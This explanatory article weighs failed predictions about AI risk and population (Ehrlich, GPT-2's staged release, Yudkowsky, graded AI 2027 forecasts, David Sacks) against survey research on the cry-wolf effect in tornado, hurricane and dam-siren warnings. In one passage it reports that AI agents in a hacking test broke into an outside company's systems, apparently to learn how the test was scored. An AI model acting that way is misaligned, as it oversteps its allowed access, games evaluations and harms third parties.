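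Skeptics answer that Ehrlich had eminent supporters too. McKenzie wrote that Ehrlich and Yudkowsky both "associate with academics, philosophers, and research scientists." Ehrlich claimed in 2009 that the scientists who had checked *The Population Bomb* included future "top leaders in the scientific enterprise," and that its message had since become "a near consensus view." Steve Milloy quoted this in The Western Journal to deny that scientists had ever agreed with Ehrlich. These two arguments conflict, because if scientists never agreed with Ehrlich, his failure is weak evidence about how far to trust experts when many of them do agree.

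The record is closer to Ehrlich's account than to Milloy's, at least on the general problem. Norman Borlaug, whose wheat did much to prevent the famines, warned in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the Green Revolution had provided only a breathing space unless population growth slowed. In 1992 about 1,700 scientists, including most of the living Nobel laureates in the sciences, signed a warning that called for stabilizing the population. But neither Borlaug nor the signers endorsed a forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.

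Support for the AI warnings has the same limitation. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone could sign it while believing the risk was 1 percent, so the statement does not support Yudkowsky's view that extinction is the most likely result.

The main difference is that Ehrlich was an authority on butterflies who made forecasts about harvests, while Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods that AI companies use. Prospect objects that people too readily assume that the makers of a technology "know best," and quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. Building AI teaches someone how the systems work, but not necessarily how governments, companies and the public will respond to them. The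 builders also disagree with one another. For example, LeCun compared fears about AI to fears about coffee, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio.

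## Have warnings about AI already failed?

Critics would not need to cite Ehrlich if the people who warn about AI had made failed predictions of their own. They usually point to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back a language model, remarks by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, and the scenario *AI 2027*. Some forecasts about AI had deadlines that have passed, so we now know whether they were right. Others are not due yet. Many warnings only state a risk, such as a 10 percent chance of extinction, and no single outcome can show that they were wrong.

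### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company published only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology." It worried that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. Newspapers shortened this to "too dangerous to release," and most people remember it that way.

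Many language researchers disliked the decision, and some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the blog of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, made a case for releasing the model but didn't claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it.

In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with a "staged release," publishing larger and larger versions and watching for misuse before each new one. According to MIT Technology Review, the first version was 8 percent of the full size and the next about a quarter. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI had found no malicious uses and knew of five other groups that had already reproduced the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far," but conceded that the company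 could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI never predicted that GPT-2 would cause a disaster, and it held the model back for less than nine months. Still, it warned of a harm that did not occur, so critics can fairly call the warning a false alarm. It is hard to argue that the delay prevented the harm, because other groups had their own copies.

In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (August 2019), OpenAI also predicted more broadly that the problems with large models were "going to grow, rather than diminish, over time." That prediction has held up better. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its much stronger later models, though none seemed to have gained a large audience. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* similarly says that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrongly predicted a rise in AI propaganda in an otherwise accurate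 2021 forecast.

### Yudkowsky's dated remarks

Yudkowsky's clearest failed predictions are old. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel collected several of them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. In 2001 he also thought that his own small team could build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He was in his early twenties, but he made these forecasts himself and their deadlines have passed, so they support the warner form of the argument better than anything Ehrlich said. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

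It is too early to judge Yudkowsky's remark about children conceived in 2022. Pessimists Archive wrote that he gave them "only" a fair chance of reaching kindergarten, but the word "only" is not in its quotation from him. Those children were born between late 2022 and late 2023, and most American children start kindergarten at five, so most of them will start in the autumn of 2028. If they do, it would count somewhat against him, since most people thought the children's survival was nearly certain. It would not refute him, because he gave that outcome a fair chance.

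In 2017 Yudkowsky also bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid him $100 up front, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if it has not. The bet is weaker evidence of his beliefs than it seems, because doubling the money over 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, and someone who thought extinction unlikely might have taken the $100 as an ordinary loan.

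### The letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter on March 22, 2023. The signers called on AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They also asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

The letter called for a six-month pause and set no date for a disaster. No major company paused in response, and civilization survived the six months. Treating September 2023 as a failed deadline repeats the mistake of reading Greta Thunberg's five years as a date for extinction. Companies have since trained several generations of models, and people have survived them, which does count against anyone who thought the next generation would probably be fatal.

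*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticized Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book for making arguments that no evidence could refute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer. Their complaint applies even better to probabilities stated without supporting arguments. The results of a thousand operations can show whether a surgeon's estimate of a 10 percent risk was right, but nobody can check an estimate of the risk of human extinction that way. The best available test is how well the same people forecast smaller events whose outcomes will be known sooner.

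### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* contains many such forecasts. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate coding and then the rest of AI research during 2027. They call it "our best guess" in the opening, which is reprinted in Climateer Investing's *The AI 2027 Report* (2025). On the day of publication, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen added, "We are highly uncertain, of course." The Astral Codex Ten post introducing the scenario had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated."

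In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the overall timing of the *AI 2027* scenario was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. He also said that detail makes any scenario less likely to come true as a whole, but that specific hypotheses are still worth having. People survive in one of the scenario's two endings, and in the other AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Even at the end of 2027, it will therefore be too early to call the catastrophe a failed prediction.

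The predictions about 2025 can now be checked. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares them with what happened, and the table shows four examples.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
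| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

### What does "65 percent of the pace" mean?

Overall, the group estimated that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, meaning that the real world took about 12 months to make the progress that the scenario predicted for 8. The figure is not the share of predictions that came true or the probability that the scenario will happen.

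In the scenario, rapid improvement from automated coding to superintelligence starts about 21 months after publication in April 2025 and ends after about 33. If progress continues at 65% of the predicted pace, dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which moves this period from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected the supply of computing power and researchers to grow more slowly, so they adjusted the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

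The figure of 65 percent is an average taken after grouping the 15 predictions by subject, because nearly half were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 percent.

They also had to correct an error in a graph they had shared. It showed the length of coding task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete 80 percent of the time. Actual progress was only 66 percent as fast as the graph's line, though slightly faster than a typical run of their 2025 model with the same timing as the story. Readers saw the graph, so 66 percent is the fairer score.

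The lowest score, 17 percent, was for "uplift," or how much AI speeds up software research. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the score came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point. AI Futures Project told another reader that the scenario came out before a trial by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. The authors had therefore overestimated uplift in early 2025.

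In the summer of 2026 the forecasters graded themselves again. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts progress at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. This is higher than their previous result, but the two are not directly comparable because they had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 coding score they had missed badly. They also admitted new errors. The worst was their prediction that public attention to AI would rise, which it had not done at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it. In their story the Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects, which apparently had not happened either.

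They calculated that at 75 percent of the pace, an "Automated Coder" would arrive in mid-2027. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. But their forecast now assumes that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible," so a missed date will not count against them if governments or companies slow it down. This assumption is reasonable, but it makes the forecast harder to test, as the condition "no major change in the present system" did for *The Limits to Growth*.

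*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* includes a spreadsheet of its scores, which makes it easier to check for favorable grading. The larger limitation is that the scores measure the speed of AI progress, not its danger. One reader of the LessWrong copy observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned," meaning that it reliably has the goals its makers intended, "until something goes properly wrong."

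### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, declared the warnings refuted in August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* summarizes his post on X. In Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, the economist Tyler Cowen reprints the post and agrees with it. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes a second White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong."

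Sacks's main argument was about competition. He said that "Doomer narratives" had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, the best models scored about the same and companies kept overtaking one another. This was still true in September 2026, when models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and a newer Anthropic model took the lead by the end of the month. The race is closer than *AI 2027* predicted, as its authors have conceded.

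But a close race in 2025 shows only that no model had yet pulled ahead by improving itself. *AI 2027* predicted that one would do so in 2027, so Sacks called the forecast wrong well over a year before it was due.

He made several other points:

- **Open models.** Sacks said that freely available models offer 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. These figures are rough, but open models have stayed close. The *AI 2027* scenario put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American leaders by mid-2026, and its authors judge that to be roughly right. Many of those Chinese models are open.
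- **Specialized products.** He expected many applications, rather than a single superintelligence, to capture the value. Nothing has refuted this, although the companies that make general models have earned even more than *AI 2027* predicted.
- **Jobs.** He called apocalyptic predictions of job loss overhyped. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, pointed to a jump in layoffs that July, but one month is weak evidence. In August 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement, which supports Sacks, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers.
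- **Human direction.** He wrote that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function," and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their work.

Later evidence counts most against Sacks's last point, that the prediction of AI contributing to its own improvement had failed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervise the work. Its employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, but Kokotajlo thinks the true figure is about 2. Even the lower estimates suggest that AI is beginning to contribute to its own improvement.

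In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company, though one could argue that they still had no objectives of their own because people had set the test. Sacks's description of AI as something that needs heavy prompting would not lead a reader to expect such an attack.

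Sacks did hedge, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that there was no guarantee the situation would continue. His description of the market in August 2025 was mostly accurate, but it did not justify the past tense of "were wrong." By January 2026 he was using the charge of pessimism to argue against regulation. *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reports that Sacks called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury" and worried about 1,200 state AI laws.

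### The worry about crying wolf

Some AI safety advocates have worried since at least 2023 that, if AI progress is slower than they expect, people will accuse them of crying wolf. Others have replied that AI will keep doing impressive things even if progress is slower, so few people will think the warnings were foolish.

For a late-2025 article in MIT Technology Review, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier. One of them, Jeffrey Ladish, said, "Thank God we have more time." Kokotajlo called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest." The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case for concern had never depended on AGI being close and "isn't about imminence."

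Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Lovely that most people in the field once expected AGI to take many decades and now expect it within a few years to 20 years. In a 2025 essay, she recalled that one writer in 2016 needed 8,500 words to justify a chance of more than 10 percent that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. Her point is that someone can push an estimate back by a few years and still expect AI far sooner than almost anyone did a decade ago. This answers the charge that the recent delay has discredited the warnings, but a change in expert opinion does not show that the new opinion is right.

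Russell is right that a danger can be real without being close. But the public mostly hears the dates, and *AI 2027* has one in its title that is earlier than its authors' median estimates. If 2027 passes uneventfully, critics will easily be able to present the title as a failed prediction, and the authors will have to explain why it differed from their estimates.

A commenter on the forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* expected effective altruists, who fund much of the work on AI safety, to lose some credibility by overestimating how near AGI is. The commenter still thought that even a 10 percent chance would justify the work. Marcus complains instead that people in power believed the forecasts. He thinks talk of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that their models were critical to national survival.

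### Forecasts that AI would be slow

Some predictions of fast AI progress have failed. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" in 2025 as mostly false. Forecasts of slow progress have failed too, sometimes badly.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters," people with excellent records on short-term questions, about the future of AI. One question was whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and the specialists 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that recent test results suggest the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating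 progress.

The superforecasters had also put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Their mistake about mathematics does not mean this estimate is too low, because an AI can be good at mathematics without being dangerous. But skeptics who cite the estimate should mention the mistake, just as they would expect Yudkowsky's supporters to mention his prediction about nanotechnology.

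Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which Palladium used as an example of alarm based on loose assumptions, underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed that better algorithms would make AI training about 30 percent more efficient each year. In a retrospective quoted by a LessWrong reader, Alexander put the actual rate at 200 percent. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed predictions that its author had made in January about the rest of the year. By March, a prediction about the length of software tasks that AI could complete looked too cautious. A prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, though that case turned out to be ambiguous.

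Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached only 81 percent. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concludes that overshooting is not a reason for forecasters as a group to change their views much. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later, so such surveys can help show which group is closer to the truth.

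A few skeptics have also made dated predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 "nothing particularly scary happens" and that AI is "still not meaningfully self-improving." These predictions are not due yet, and the words "particularly" and "meaningfully" will make them hard to judge. Someone could already argue that the attack on Hugging Face was scary enough to refute the first.

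## Do people ignore warnings after false alarms?

One form of the argument from failed predictions depends on the cry-wolf effect, also called the false alarm effect, in which people who hear many false alarms stop responding to new warnings. Most field evidence on the effect comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and soon learn which were false. Tornadoes in the United States kill more people in places where false alarms are common, but surveys have produced conflicting results on whether residents there are less likely to act on a warning.

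### The false alarm ratio

Researchers sum up the record of a warning system with the false alarm ratio, which is the share of its warnings that turned out to be false:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + correct warnings)

If forecasters issue 100 tornado warnings and no tornado follows 75 of them, the false alarm ratio is 75 percent. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts the actual ratio for the United States at 74 percent over about five years.

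The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as correct only if a tornado touches down inside the warned area while the warning is in effect. If one touches down a mile outside the area, or ten minutes after the warning expires, the warning is officially a false alarm.

The false alarm ratio leaves out missed events, so forecasters could lower it by not issuing warnings when they are unsure. About a quarter of tornadoes already arrive without a warning, according to *Tornadoes Without Warning*. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) note in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that the national ratio has fallen since 2012, but forecasters have also been detecting a smaller share of tornadoes and giving people less notice.

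The official false-alarm ratio is also quite different from what a resident sees, because a tornado's path is narrow and most houses in the warned area escape damage even when the warning is correct. Suppose the path covers 1 percent of the area. If 75 percent of warnings are false alarms, the chance that a warning ends in damage to a particular house is 0.25 × 0.01, or 1 in 400. If forecasters cut the ratio to 50 percent, the chance rises to 1 in 200. Either way, a family that shelters every time will nearly always find the house undamaged.

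### Casualties and sheltering

If false alarms make people slower to take shelter, tornadoes should kill more people where false alarms are common. Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They used a statistical regression to compare casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with higher and lower false alarm ratios, while holding other factors constant.

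An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. One standard deviation is roughly how far a typical area's ratio is from the average. With that increase, a tornado that would otherwise have killed 10 people would kill about 11 to 13. The estimates vary because Simmons and Sutter calculated the ratio over several areas and periods, but they found an effect each time.

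Simmons and Sutter also estimated that a fall in the national false alarm ratio during those years had reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent. But forecasters who wait for better evidence to avoid false alarms give people less time, and earlier warnings affected casualties by about as much as false alarms did. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

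Deaths are the most important outcome to measure here, but they are only indirect evidence about behavior, because the casualty records do not show whether the victims heard the warning, believed it, or had anywhere safe to go.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and his colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews with residents of 17 counties, within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning. They compared the answers with each county's official false alarm ratio over about three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. For each 10-point increase in the ratio, the odds of acting were about 18 percent lower. If half the residents of one county act, about 40 percent would be expected to act in a county with a ratio 20 points higher. The odds of taking shelter, compared with doing nothing, fell more steeply, by about 39 percent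 for each 10 points.

Trainor and colleagues called their finding the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarm ratios and protective behavior, and urged "significant caution" about it. Only 11 percent of the households they tried to reach took part. Two-thirds of those interviewed were women and nearly a third were over 65.

A more serious problem is that 17 counties give only 17 ratios to compare, however many people live in them. The storms also differed: residents of Riley County, Kansas, had just been through a violent tornado, while those of Tulsa had heard a warning with no tornado. The statistical model did not include storm strength, so if the counties with low ratios also happened to have more frightening storms, that could explain why more of their residents took shelter.

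Interviewees also rated how often false alarms happened in their area, from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time). Sixty-five percent answered 1 or 2, although the official false-alarm ratio was above 50 percent in most of the counties. Once the model controlled for other factors, the official ratio did not predict these answers, and the answers did not predict who took action. These results are puzzling because the cry-wolf explanation seems to require that people notice the false alarms.

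A recent tornado might have improved people's opinion of the warnings, since 14 of the 17 events included a confirmed tornado. Or people may pick up the habit of ignoring sirens from their neighbors without keeping count themselves. The link between the official ratio and behavior may also have come from other differences among the counties.

### What people say they do

Lim and his colleagues found the same gap between what people believe and the official record, but no sign of a cry-wolf effect in behavior. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states, with separate surveys for people in mobile homes, who are especially likely to die in tornadoes.

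On average, participants guessed that 39 percent of the tornado warnings in their area were false, but the real average for their counties was about 87 percent. Roughly 30 percent of them lived in counties where every tornado warning over the previous five years had been false. People in counties with higher false alarm rates did not give higher guesses.

The official false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action after an alert. People who believed that more of the alerts were false alarms were more likely to say they had acted, which is the opposite of what the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. The odds were about 8 percent higher for each additional 10 percentage points of alerts they believed were false. People who considered the alerts accurate were also more likely to say they had acted.

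These two results are hard to explain as effects of trust. Perhaps people who take warnings seriously pay more attention to them, and so remember more of the times they took shelter unnecessarily. The surveys asked about past actions and present opinions at the same time, so they cannot show which came first.

About 58 percent of participants agreed that false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 55 percent said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act, so at least one in eight agreed with both. Looking for more information is sensible when a hurricane is two days away but risky when a tornado may arrive within minutes. After a false alarm, people mostly reported feeling more relieved and grateful, and no angrier.

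Those who had not acted could choose from a list of reasons. Only 459 people said they had not believed the alert was accurate, while 1,341 had not believed the storm was a threat. Another 868 said that previous experience indicated they were not in danger. This group may include people who had sheltered from several tornadoes that never came, whose answers would reflect a cry-wolf effect.

People in Denver were similarly forgiving about floods. Barnes (2006), in *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms*, analyzed a mail survey of 419 people who lived in or beside floodplains. In the survey, 78 percent said they would prefer more warnings even if that meant more false alarms or close calls, and 77 percent said one or two of these would not reduce their confidence in later warnings.

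The first statement began "Realizing it's difficult to predict flash floods," which gave people a reason to excuse the forecasters before answering. The second asked about only one or two false alarms. Barnes also warned that people may not do what they say they will. Only 16.5 percent of those who received the questionnaire returned it.

### Two hurricanes that missed

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered the coast to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha in July and again for Hurricane Fran in September. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports interviews that Dow and another geographer, Susan Cutter, conducted less than two weeks after Fran. They spoke with 128 residents of Hilton Head and 143 of Myrtle Beach, both in South Carolina, outside grocery and discount stores.

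Of these, 42 percent had left for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran. The first false alarm may still have discouraged some people from leaving, because Fran was the stronger storm and even more people might have left if Bertha had never happened.

A better clue is how few people switched from leaving to staying. Dow reported that 76 percent made the same choice both times. If these percentages all describe the same people, then about 21 percent stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, and only about 3 percent did the opposite. Even if all of that 3 percent had lost faith in the warnings, they would be about 1 in 14 of the people who evacuated for Bertha.

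Dow and Cutter also asked whether people would evacuate for another hurricane. About a third said yes, 21 percent said no, and 48 percent said it depended, usually on the storm's strength and path. Among those who said no, a few complained that "government leaders cried wolf too often," but more thought their homes were safe. Needless evacuations in 1996 can't explain the refusal of the 81 percent of this group who had stayed home for both storms that year.

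Dow concluded that false alarms played only a minor role in people's decisions, but she also thought government officials had become much less credible. Fewer than 2 percent of the people whose decision depended on circumstances said it would depend on official orders, and more interviewees named the Weather Channel than the governor as their most reliable source. The researchers had no survey from before Bertha, so they could not tell whether the false alarms had caused this loss of credibility. People may have relied less on the governor simply because television covered storms around the clock.

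### Why do the studies disagree?

The researchers compared different things:

| Study | Record of false alarms | Response measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official county ratio | Reported action after a recent event | Less action where the ratio was higher |
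| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported action after a recent event | No clear effect |
| Lim and colleagues | Official county ratio | Reported past action | No clear effect |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Reported past action | More action where the perceived ratio was higher |
| Dow | Two evacuation orders | Reported evacuation | Little sign of an effect |

Part of the conflict may come from the difference between acting and acting in time. Lim and colleagues counted both going to a safe place and collecting supplies as protective action. Someone who gathered flashlights but took cover too late would have counted as acting, and might also have appeared in the casualty figures. A study by Bimal Paul and colleagues of the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, which killed about 160 people, supports this possibility. It found that people there, who were used to frequent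 false alarms, were slow to respond. False alarms could therefore lead to more deaths without much changing the number of people who eventually act.

Studies of the perceived false-alarm ratio disagree. Trainor's group found that it made no clear difference, and Lim's found that people who perceived more false alarms took more protective action. But in 2017 Sabrina Jauernic and Matthew van den Broeke found, in a survey of students in Nebraska, that those who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter. The researchers surveyed different kinds of people, asked them different questions, and in each case had them estimate a number they had probably never thought about. Although the official ratio is a better measure of what forecasters did, it is a worse measure of what residents believe about it.

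Regional differences are another possible explanation. More Americans die in tornadoes in the Southeast than anywhere else, partly because so many people there live in mobile homes. The region also has many weak, short-lived tornadoes, which are hard to forecast. So the same places can have high false alarm ratios and vulnerable residents, and their casualties would be high even if everyone obeyed every warning. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for several such factors, including the strength of each tornado and the amount of advance warning, but they could adjust only for factors that had been measured.

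Lim's surveys avoid some of this problem because everyone in them lived in the Southeast. The effect of the official ratio disappeared, which fits the suspicion that regional differences produced the earlier results. But the counties in his surveys averaged only 12 or 13 tornado warnings over five years, so one tornado more or less changes a typical county's ratio by about eight points, which residents could easily miss. An effect that depends on larger differences, or on decades of experience, would be hard to find this way.

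### Close calls

Residents may also disagree with the weather service about which warnings were false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen as predicted, such as a funnel cloud that never touched the ground. Another 35 percent described a warning given without good reason, and some of them accused forecasters of lying. About 7 percent described a test or a broken siren, and 2 percent said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

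In a 2007 article, Barnes and four colleagues argued that sorting outcomes only into hits, misses, false alarms and correct decisions not to warn is too crude. They proposed a continuum of accuracy with a separate category for close calls, in which the danger is real but passes to one side or turns out weaker than forecast. Someone who sees a neighboring town in ruins may conclude that the warning was right and that they were lucky.

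Both hurricanes in Dow and Cutter's study, Bertha and Fran, were close calls. Their winds did some damage in South Carolina, and television showed what they had done in North Carolina. The evacuees' patience therefore doesn't show that people will tolerate warnings about storms that never existed. Many tornado "false alarms" are also more like these close calls than the shepherd boy's lies, since residents can often see that a dangerous storm came through. This might be why people in the Southeast believed that so few of their warnings were false.

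The official ratio counts all of these cases the same way. Two counties could both have a ratio of 75 percent, one because tornadoes kept landing just outside the warned area and the other because forecasters kept misreading harmless storms. If Barnes and her colleagues are right, people in the second county should trust warnings less, and a study that uses only the official ratio would not detect the difference.

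Newer research has not settled the question. In 2022 Yohei Sawada and colleagues built a computer model of flood warnings and found that changes in public trust mattered more in places where floods were rare. But they had built the cry-wolf effect into the model, so their results show only what would follow if the effect exists. Laboratory experiments have found cry-wolf effects, although the participants were not deciding whether to leave their homes. Sarah DeYoung of the University of Delaware told the science magazine Nautilus that some communities had shown "hyper vigilance" after false alarms, while others had become less vigilant.

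### The dam sirens at Carnation

Carnation, Washington, is a case with no close calls. About 2,000 people live there, some 14 river miles below a 200-foot dam that holds 18 billion gallons of water, according to Seattle Public Utilities, which runs the dam. If the dam broke, a wave as high as 30 feet could reach the town. For decades the utility tested the warning sirens every Wednesday at noon, and residents learned from childhood that a siren at any other time meant they should head for high ground.

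On July 28, 2020, workers servicing the dam's warning system set off the alarm by accident. The dam was fine, but the sirens sounded for more than 40 minutes, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed and told everyone to evacuate. People grabbed their children and pets, and traffic out of town came to a standstill.

KUOW's *Multiple false alarms warning of a dam failure* counted eight false alarms at Tolt Dam in four years. Valley Record's *SPU, Carnation investigating false alert from Tolt Dam warning system* (2023) reports that the sirens went off twice in one day in June 2023. That August, after the sixth false alarm, Carnation declared a state of emergency. Seattle installed a new system, which residents at first complained was too quiet. In March 2024, the new system also sounded a false evacuation order.

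After the latest false alarm, FOX 13 Seattle's *Carnation evacuated by another false alarm from Tolt River Dam* reported that the siren had prompted everyone in town to evacuate immediately. But the mayor, Jim Ribail, told Nautilus that each time the alarm sounded, he drove to the evacuation site in the hills and found that "nobody's coming up." Neither account includes a count of who left, and some people may have gone elsewhere. Ribail's account is still the better evidence, because he was at the place where evacuees were supposed to gather.

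Collienne Becker, who had expected to die during the first alarm, described her reaction as "the 'cry wolf' thing." She said if the siren sounded again she would panic, but would wait to find out whether it was real, because she no longer trusted it. She knew waiting was probably wrong. She had also started leaving town every Wednesday to avoid hearing the test.

Becker was still terrified of the siren when she stopped believing it, although people usually picture the cry-wolf effect as boredom with warnings. Ribail likewise complained of "panic, fear, and ongoing PTSD" in a statement quoted in Living Snoqualmie's *Seattle’s Evacuation Alarm Causes Carnation Residents to Panic*. But the director of the local senior center said the false alarms had left her organization better prepared to evacuate.

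The Carnation case resembles Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf more closely than any of the weather studies do, because one source repeatedly gave the same people the same false message when there was no danger nearby. But it is much weaker evidence than a survey, because it rests mostly on a few interviews and nobody measured how residents would have responded before 2020.

According to the City of Carnation's *Be Dam Ready*, the town asked Seattle to reconnect the sirens, and Seattle did so and planned a full test and evacuation drill for November 1, 2025. The sirens would now be tested once a year instead of once a week.

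### How far do these findings apply to climate and AI?

Warnings about storms and broken dams are local and quick to check. A tornado warning covers a specific area and usually expires within an hour, so people there can soon tell whether it was right. Someone who has lived through a dozen has had the chance to learn how reliable they are. By contrast, the central claim of *The Limits to Growth* has a deadline of 2072, and many warnings about AI have no deadline. Most people will never see such a prediction succeed or fail. They are more likely to learn about the record of such predictions from an editorial, so their opinion may depend on who chose the examples.

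In the United States, the National Weather Service issues all official tornado warnings, and Carnation's sirens all belonged to one utility. Having a single source makes it possible to calculate a false alarm ratio and gives residents one institution to trust or distrust. Warnings about climate and AI come from scientists, politicians, activists, company employees and journalists, who often disagree with one another. There is no official list of these warnings, so there is no agreed total from which to calculate a ratio.

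The Issues & Insights board held Paul Ehrlich's failure against Jacob Coxon, who was born decades after *The Population Bomb* appeared. The tornado studies cannot show whether ordinary listeners do the same, because they never tested whether a false alarm from one source makes people ignore warnings from another. If listeners judge each speaker separately, an old failure should do less damage than the false alarms did in Carnation. If they lump all the speakers together, the damage could be harder to repair, because nobody can fix the source of the false alarms the way a utility can replace a faulty siren.

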